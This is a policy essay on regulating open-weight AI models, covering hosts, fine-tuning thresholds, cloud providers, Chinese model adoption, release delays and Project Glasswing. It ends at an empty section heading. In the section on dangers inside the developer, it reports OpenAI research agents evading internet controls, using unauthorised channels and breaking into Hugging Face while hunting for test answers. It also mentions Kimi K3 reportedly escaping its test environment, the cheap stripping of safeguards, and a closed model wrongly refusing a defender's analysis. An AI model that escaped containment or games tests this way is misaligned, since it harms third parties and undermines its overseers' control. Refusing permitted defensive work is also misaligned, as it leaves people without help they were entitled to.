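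Hosts can find exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an uploader can evade the check by compressing the model or training it briefly. A host could instead test how each uploaded model behaves, which would catch more altered copies but cost much more.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a ban would work better than critics expect. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that users depend on hosts such as Hugging Face and on American cloud companies, and that a ban can cover both. He also argues that driving a dangerous model underground would make it unattractive to ordinary companies. That is probably true, but ordinary companies are not the main source of deliberate misuse.

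Governments could instead make hosts wait a few weeks before offering a new model above some capability threshold, while officials test it. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. But if the developer published on ModelScope on the first day, a rule that covered only Western hosts would delay those hosts' law-abiding users more than anyone else.

### Companies that modify the model

A company that retrains a downloaded model may become responsible for the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes a provider in its own right if

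compute used for the modification > one-third of the compute used to train the original

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider has to document only what it changed.

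Rakuten AI 3.0 shows how much a company would have to modify a model to become its provider in Europe. Rakuten, a Japanese internet group, developed this Japanese-language model in a government-backed programme. It appears to be built on DeepSeek V3, judging by a configuration file that Rakuten published with the weights and outside users examined. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If Rakuten offered its model in Europe, it would become a provider only after training on about 5 trillion more tokens, assuming the same number of active parameters. Adapting a model to a language or a task usually takes far less training.

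Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, may have far exceeded the compute threshold for becoming a provider. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and Lee Robinson, who works on Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base. Anysphere would then have used three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the amount that makes it a provider. Using Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, the total is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, though Moonshot's original was below it. If these rough figures are right, European duties would apply to Anysphere, an American company that sells to Europeans and is much easier to regulate than Moonshot.

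The guideline works badly for the small changes that matter most for misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of compute. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour, $5,000 buys 2,000 chip-hours, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of the 3.3 × 10^24 threshold, so whoever uploads the altered model does not become a provider.

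A rule against misuse would have to be based on what the modification does. It could, for instance, ban the distribution of models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Anonymous uploaders would ignore the rule, but hosts could still identify many of their models without elaborate tests, because uploaders often label them "uncensored" to help others find them.

### Cloud providers

Some cloud companies, including Microsoft and Google, run open-weight models themselves and sell access to them (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). Such a company has much the same control over its users as the developer of a closed model, so a law could require it to restore many of the safeguards that open release removes.

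Other customers rent a bare machine and install the model themselves. The provider knows who pays and how much computing power they use, but normally not which model is running or what they ask it. A law could require the provider to check customers' identities and keep records, which would help police after an attack. These measures would not block harmful answers, as a filter can, unless the provider also inspected what customers did on their machines. Hospitals and banks would have good reasons to object to such inspection.

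The November chip rule requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Its threshold is meant for companies that train large models, and someone who rents an eight-chip server to run Kimi K3.1 Pro reaches about 1% of it. Extending the checks to every such server would cover many thousands of harmless customers, and a criminal could still evade them through a front company, a stolen identity or a cloud provider in another country.

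The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposes, more practically, that the Commerce Department set security-testing practices for cloud companies that deploy models from untrusted developers, and publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release. A cloud company could wait for that assessment before selling access. Three days is very short for a full test, but CAISI has shown that it can examine a foreign open-weight model without the developer's cooperation.

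### Businesses that build on Chinese models

Some of the best figures on adoption come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the service's American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Across the whole service, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of tokens in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review. It also reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times and form the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

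OpenRouter is not a representative sample. It may overstate the share of Chinese models because its customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, while many large users of American models buy directly from the developer. But it also leaves out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines, so the true share could be higher or lower. Downloads are an even rougher guide because one company may download the same model many times.

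Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere gave the House committees more detail. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports. Another model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

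Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Restrictions on payments to Moonshot or Alibaba would therefore do little to stop this kind of use, and a regulator could not find it in the developers' sales records.

Running a model on American servers also removes the common worry that customers' data will go to China. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. This is right about data, but the server's owner may still not know about a flaw in the weights. According to Uren, DoorDash deals with that uncertainty by treating the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

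A government can more easily tell its own agencies what to use. An order that became public in October bans DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It does not cover private companies, or Qwen, Kimi and GLM. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the House committees want to ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work under federal contracts. They also want to remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

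Extending the ban to contractors could also affect sales outside government, because a supplier may drop Chinese models altogether rather than maintain a separate product for federal customers. But Congress would have to decide when a retrained model no longer counts as Chinese. Composer 2 was built on weights from Beijing and may have received most of its training in America. It could count as American under a test based on compute, although any hidden flaw in the original weights might survive retraining.

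Another proposal would let companies such as Airbnb keep using Chinese models but require them to disclose that use on their websites. The Treasury and the White House science office were considering such a rule in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb could comply easily because it knows which models it runs. A small business that buys a chatbot from a supplier may not know which model is inside, so a useful rule would also require suppliers to tell their customers.

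### Private users

Governments have the least control over a person who runs a model at home. The developer has no account to close, and the only record of the conversation may be on that person's machine. Existing criminal law covers a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI, but police have to find the attacker first.

That person may also be abroad. In late September and early October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. A South Korean or American ban on the model would not necessarily have stopped an attacker outside both countries.

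MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous weights with bans on guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce despite widespread evasion. The comparison fairly shows that an imperfect ban can still reduce harm. But police can recognise a gun or an illegal image by looking at it, while someone has to test a model's weights to learn whether they are dangerous. An American ban on possession would also face a First Amendment challenge. A federal appeals court treated encryption source code as speech in 1999, though judges might treat weights differently because they are numbers that nobody reads.

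### The American dispute of summer 2026

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, American officials accused the company of illegally distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to be much use as a source. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, and Beijing promised to retaliate.

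Officials also considered restricting use inside the United States. Just Security lists emergency powers over commercial transactions, export controls, a ban on use in government systems, disclosure requirements, and warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban.

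Each of the stronger measures has legal problems. The emergency-powers statute does not let a president regulate the import of "informational materials", and courts relied partly on that exception when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Moonshot could argue that the exception also covers published weights, though no court appears to have decided this.

Just Security recommends that companies take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. But a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that this power covers physical goods, not electronically transmitted data, so it probably doesn't cover downloaded models.

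The strongest argument for restrictions is that waiting could make them much more expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models could be harder to replace, since companies can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. Beijing has also proposed export controls on its most capable models, so businesses that depend on Chinese updates might lose access to them. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, made a similar case for action to the Commerce Secretary in *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

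The comparison is imperfect because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer stops publishing new ones. Uren also finds the committees vague about specific dangers. They warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, which could be said of any AI system. He takes the commercial threat more seriously and thinks the United States should build good open-weight models of its own, as the committees also recommend.

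Nearly 200 start-ups and other technology companies wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose a broad ban and ask for targeted safeguards instead, The Next Web reported. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that the letter called for strong American open-weight models and "continued access" to foreign ones. Start-ups have a financial stake in that access, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

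A second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 eventual signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. The letter defended open weights in general and did not mention Chinese models. The signatories conceded that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

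The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this argument by showing that an open-weight model can help defenders. According to Just Security, the company first tried to use a closed American model to analyse the attack data, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The case does not show that open release helps defenders more than attackers, and a closed developer could solve the same problem by giving verified defenders special access.

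Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that domestic rules which penalise open-weight models would let other countries take the lead in them. This is a good objection to rules that apply only to American developers, but it has less force against a test that a Chinese model must also pass before an American cloud company can sell access to it.

Two days before the second letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies had called for closer scrutiny of open-weight models. The critics it cites, including administration adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI later signed the letter, but according to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that both companies were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese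 open models.

Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

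Amodei also disputed the claim that wider access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he argued, a capable model might let someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. This is his strongest point, though it depends on how much a model can help with the practical work. Tests can provide evidence on that only if they include versions with the safeguards removed.

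Anthropic's commercial interest does not make the argument wrong. That interest is more relevant to the company's call for action against industrial-scale distillation, which Just Security describes as an indirect way to exclude Chinese competitors. Amodei answers that distillation helps an authoritarian government catch up whether or not a company publishes the resulting weights.

Just Security and MacCarthy would both require models to pass tests before entering the American market. China already makes companies submit models for review before offering them to the public there, so it would have difficulty objecting in principle. MacCarthy adds that exempting open models wastes bargaining power with Beijing. He also argues that open models need checks for more than deliberate misuse, citing security researchers who say Kimi K3 escaped its test environment.

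Such a rule could be effective with hosts, cloud companies and businesses. It could not guarantee that a model is tested before release, because that depends on the foreign developer. If Moonshot released a model before it was tested and the model then failed, American companies would have to stop offering it, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have it. Amodei acknowledges that effective testing would have to be global and include China.

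### What Washington had done by December

In August, officials were considering whether to add open-weight models to the White House's voluntary testing programme, Mitchell reported. GLM-5.3 soon gave them a reason to do so, at least for cyberattacks. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework's text was still secret, so outsiders could not check whether it had changed.

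Adding open models to the programme would probably change American developers' behaviour more than Chinese developers'. A source told Axios that the programme relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

The US government did not impose the broad restrictions on Chinese models either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had put no company on the Entity List over the distillation claims. In November, The Straits Times reported that officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. The DeepSeek order and the chip rule were narrower measures, and the disclosure requirement was only under discussion.

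Political pressure may nevertheless have affected at least one large user. Anysphere told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Anysphere now belongs to SpaceX, which develops its own models, so it can give up the Chinese models more easily than a start-up that would have to buy a replacement.

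## What domestic rules still achieve

Because Washington has left Chinese models almost unrestricted, Americans can still download the best of them. Critics of domestic safety rules conclude that such rules are symbolic: developers at home pay for tests and safeguards, while anyone can get the dangerous capability from abroad. The claim needs four premises:

1. The foreign model is as good as the regulated one at the dangerous task.
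2. The harm comes from people who could use either model.
3. Those people can afford to run the foreign model.
4. They would switch to it when the regulated model refuses to help.

If all four are true, the regulated developer's safeguards prevent almost no harm. If even one is false, they may prevent a good deal.

Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026 against a restriction on its own model, Claude Fable 5. The government apparently feared that someone had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards. According to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the demonstration of this bypass had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. If that is correct, blocking Fable 5 did not make those flaws any harder to find. But other models may not be able to find everything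 Fable 5 could.

### Misuse by outsiders

The premises fit cyberattacks best. An attacker has no reason to care who trained a model, and attackers already use AI for this work. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The person who broke into South Korean banks this autumn reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

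Cost is a weak obstacle to misuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the price of running a system as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. To use the largest open-weight models, an attacker can rent a server or buy access from a company that runs them without filters.

The foreign model's weaker capability is a bigger obstacle for an attacker, at least for a time. GLM-5.3 has roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, but not at carrying out whole operations. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Z.AI expects China to have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of 2026, while the think tank IAPS puts the date at February 2027. On those forecasts, an attacker who needs all of Mythos Preview's capabilities would have to wait nine or ten months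 from its release in April.

Some people would also give up after a refusal instead of switching models. A professional criminal will try the next model, but a bored teenager or an employee with a grudge may not bother. Safeguards on the most popular closed models therefore keep stopping such people even after an equally capable model is available to download, though nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

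The critics are right about determined attackers once the lag has passed. Whether the rules achieved anything depends on what happened in the months before that.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a new closed model would cause one unit of harm a month for 24 months if its developer released it without safeguards. Safeguards stop 90% of that harm until an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, and then every attacker switches to it. The safeguards prevent 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units out of 24, or 15%.

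Now suppose defenders use the four months to repair software, and this halves the harm in the remaining 20 months. That prevents another 10 units, for a total of 13.6, or about 57%. More generally, the share of harm prevented is

(s × L + h × (T − L)) ÷ T

where s is the share of harm that safeguards stop during the lag, L is the lag in months, h is the share of later harm that defenders prevent because they had the extra time, and T is the whole period.

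| Assumptions (T = 24 months, s = 90%) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 4-month lag, defenders make no use of it | 15% |
| 4-month lag, defenders cut later harm by a tenth | 23% |
| 4-month lag, defenders cut later harm by half | 57% |
| 10-month lag, defenders make no use of it | 37.5% |
| 4-month lag, defenders make no use of it, but a fifth of later harm would come from people who never switch | 30% |

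These percentages depend on generous simplifications. Harm arrives unevenly, and safeguards that stop 90% of it in the first week may stop less once people share ways around them. The percentages also depend on the foreign developer reaching the same capability on the same date whatever the domestic developer does, although holding a model back gives others less to copy.

The 57% figure also depends on defenders doing the repairs only because of the delay. If they would have done the same work in the first four months anyway, with attackers already active, total harm without safeguards would be 4 + 10 = 14 units. The safeguards would still prevent 3.6 of them, or about 26%. So a government that wants the larger benefit has to make sure defenders get early access and the staff to use it.

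The assumption that a delay halves later harm is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because defences against biological weapons may take years to develop. For biological weapons, a four-month delay prevents little harm after those four months.

### What defenders did with early access to Mythos

Project Glasswing is the best evidence on how defenders use such a delay. Anthropic launched it in April 2026, giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. No law required this, so the project shows what a delay can achieve, but its results can't be credited to regulation.

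According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

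Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found it odd that there were so few patches and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

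The numbers looked worse in November, when Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed, according to Patrick Garrity's count from the company's public ledger in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. It had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates.

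That count probably understates how useful the project was. The ledger opened with 23,019 findings, the same number Anthropic gave for its scan of open-source projects, so it appears to leave out what partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber all those in the ledger. Garrity himself has tracked 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

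Much of the work of handling the flaws found by Anthropic's Glasswing has fallen on software maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, got 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 described no vulnerability and six were minor.

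Only two of the 442 catalogued flaws are known to have helped real attackers. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the flaws were patched before attackers could use them, and the count doesn't cover the thousands of findings that are still secret.

The timing is more worrying, because the ledger showed 202 fixes among 26,153 findings on 8 September, when people could already download GLM-5.3. Security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so a four-month lag would leave users about one month to install the repair. The White House programme's window of up to 30 days for trusted partners is much too short for the whole process. Even a published patch can help attackers, as Epoch AI's Firefox exploits showed.

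Defenders with paid staff move faster. In three weeks, companies patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on public sale. This suggests that people to check and install fixes are scarcer than models that can find flaws. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion and says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed. It has also released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan when they have time to deal with the results.

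Halving later harm may be a reasonable assumption for a company like Mozilla, but a reduction of even a tenth could be optimistic for software that volunteers maintain. A government might therefore gain more by paying maintainers to patch faster during a four-month delay than by spending the same money to extend the delay by a month.

### Dangers inside the developer

Regulated developers themselves cause some of the most serious dangers, so foreign releases do not affect these. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the clearest case.

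OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. The most important was a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that only OpenAI staff could use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

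Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching its datasets for answers to ExploitGym, a test of skill at developing exploits. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. This makes malice an unlikely explanation, but it is not very comforting, since the agents did the damage while pursuing an ordinary test score.

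The behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI eventually contacted Hugging Face to have the stolen credentials revoked, and only then learned that its models were behind the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

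The "symbolic" argument barely applies to this breach, because no outsider asked the model for help and so none could have switched to Kimi or GLM after a refusal. The breach would have happened the same way even if Moonshot had published an equally capable model the week before.

Domestic rules might have prevented the Hugging Face incident if they had covered internal use. A test before public release would not have helped, because the main model involved was never released. But the contents page of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on the company's commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI was not using those guardrails on its most dangerous experiments. A legal duty to monitor internal agents at least as closely as customers' agents would cost companies little compared with most of the duties in the FRONTIER Act.

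Outside inspection might also have helped. The behaviour was present for a little over two months, so a verifier who visited once every six months would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of visiting during that time. Evaluators who worked inside the company all year would have had a better chance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators this kind of employee-like access and wants governments to require it of other frontier developers.

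A law could also stop OpenAI from deciding what outsiders examine. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published an analysis of the incident. According to a second report in Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the warnings in May and June, which are more useful for judging how the company supervises its models.

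The breach was one of several incidents. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other systems that OpenAI's agents entered or misused over the summer, including a German software wiki and a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He offers no calculation for that forecast, but the incidents so far are enough to justify rules on internal testing.

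Foreign releases also do not remove the danger of stolen weights. A thief who copies an unreleased American model gets its capability at once, without waiting for an open-weight developer to catch up. Parrack, citing a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, says that frontier developers are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. Security rules therefore protect the delay before open-weight developers catch up, which the other safeguards depend on. These rules matter less for an older model once an equally capable one is free to download.

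The same reasoning applies to automated AI research. Amodei thinks it has drastically sped up progress since the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The danger depends on how much freedom the developer gives its systems and how well it checks their work, so the release of an open-weight model in China does not reduce the risk from careless research in San Francisco.

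American rules cannot stop a Chinese developer from making the same mistakes, but they reduce the danger that arises in the United States. That is worth doing because many of the most capable models are there.

### Customers and talent

Rules could still do more harm than good if they drove customers and researchers to unregulated rivals. The American government came close to testing this on customers on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

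The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). There appear to be no published figures on how many customers left during those nineteen days, or whether any of them switched to a Chinese model. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than a week before the controls, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could have gone back to Opus 4.8.

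Even good data on the suspension would be little help in judging ordinary safety duties, because customers notice when a product disappears overnight but not when its developer files an incident report. The suspension may still have a lasting effect, because it gave businesses a reason to keep in reserve a downloaded model that nobody can switch off by order.

A customer who switches to an open-weight model may not bring its developer any revenue. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because the Chinese companies give their best models away. American developers would therefore lose more revenue, which could pay for research, than their Chinese rivals would gain.

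There is little sign that researchers are leaving. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019; 87 still did in 2025. She says that Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and that a shortage of chips leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas. However, 80,000 Hours notes that a growing share of the top researchers who study in China are staying there to work. None of this evidence isolates the effect of regulation, but a yearly audit seems unlikely to persuade researchers to give up an eightfold difference in pay.

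Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a broader version of this point in November 2025, arguing that safety rules affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt. The essay estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. The measured gap between the two countries' best models is now much shorter, so there is less room for burdensome rules than the essay assumed. Its main point still holds for duties that use hardly any chips, such as publishing a risk framework.

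Safety failures also cause delays. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If better supervision had prevented some of these, it might have been worth the expense.

### The cost of restricting open models

Several American proposals would restrict open-weight models themselves. Gomes argues that if a government limits access without offering a supervised alternative, users move to places where nobody can watch them. Much of his evidence is indirect. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that a restriction leaves the world less safe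 than no restriction would.

His argument has more force for poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and some of those have no specialised AI chips. A hospital elsewhere may have to choose between running a small downloaded model and sending patients' records abroad. A restriction aimed at attackers would make that choice harder for the hospital, but a capable attacker could get a copy of the model from another site.

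Defenders have a similar complaint, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports it. Kevin Xu, an analyst of Chinese technology, told ChinaTalk that a Mythos-level model is as good at patching flaws as it is at exploiting them. Glasswing partly supports this. The model found enormous numbers of flaws for defenders, but overworked volunteers still had to check them and users still had to install the repairs, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

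The safety-research case for open weights is strongest for work on a model's internals, since other work depends less on having the weights. Gomes cites a 2024 study that undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The researchers did this to Llama 2, whose weights were public, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. The result counts against the view that closed models are safe, but it also shows that researchers can find some serious weaknesses without downloading a model.

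If a government restricted only domestic open models, outside researchers would probably keep working with Chinese ones. They would learn a lot about Qwen and GLM, and less about the models the government is responsible for regulating.

### How much lead permits a slowdown

Audits and safeguards leave the speed of research largely unchanged. In his September essay, Amodei goes further and proposes "pacing", in which developers would limit how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

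But in a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies have over those under authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. If they slow down more, he writes, developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He expressed this long-standing concern in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, calling the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

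If American developers lead by six months and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the Americans lose half a month of their lead each month and all of it after a year. On these assumptions, Amodei's limit allows six months of delay in total, however the developers spread it out, which is well short of the year or two he would like.

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would not also slow down, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work, for instance through distillation or by copying proven methods. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change.

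That result is encouraging for rules that delay releases. It is less reassuring about dangers inside the developer, because a company may use a model internally while holding it back. Ideas can also still spread through research papers, departing employees and spies.

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by looking at computing power. He thinks this is America's real lead, and puts it at about nine to one. A leading American developer has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American developer could then slow its research to little more than half speed and still keep pace. Estimates of the national advantage vary widely, and 80,000 Hours puts it at about 16 to one. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips from China.

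In December 2026 Qian replied that the size of the lead is not really what keeps Americans from slowing down. When she visited Washington, people told her that the United States should first get further ahead and could then slow down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. As far as she could tell from American policy, the answer was always "the larger, the better". Tests had shown China months behind throughout the previous year, yet people kept describing it as catching up or even winning.

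She thinks this happens because people support the claim with whatever Chinese advantage they can find. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Some also say China has more data, but only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese, and developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material. If every such advantage counts as a reason to wait, people can always use "get ahead first" to argue against regulation.

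A few conversations in Washington are thin evidence of what officials in general believe, but prominent statements support her. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". On that view, no lead would be large enough to allow a slowdown. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump has opposed a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Companies have used the same argument for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when it was considering how to regulate Facebook.

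Amodei's position is more precise than these, because he treats the lead as a quantity that democracies may use up. But he also wants them to keep it as large as possible, and they cannot do both with the same six months. He could answer that tighter chip controls would first enlarge the lead and safety work would then use up the added time. Qian's question would still need an answer, because somebody has to decide when the first stage ends. A legislator who accepted Amodei's limit could decide that in advance, for example by requiring slower development whenever an independent body finds that the lead exceeds four months.

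Most of the duties now in law would pass even a strict version of Amodei's test. A month of testing before release is short compared with a lead of four to eight months, and it need not slow research. A company can file an incident report or allow an audit while it trains its next model.

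## China's own limits on open-weight releases

The Chinese government has more power than the American one to stop companies from releasing model weights, though people who warn that safety rules would hand the lead to China often assume that Chinese developers may release whatever they like. Beijing already reviews chatbots before they reach the Chinese public, and since October 2026 it has made companies register some exports of AI technology. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek have released their weights more freely than OpenAI and Anthropic, which choose to keep those of their best models private. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, from the Stanford researcher Graham Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, points out that nobody knows whether Washington would stop the leading American companies from releasing such weights, because they have not tried.

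### What Chinese law checks before a launch

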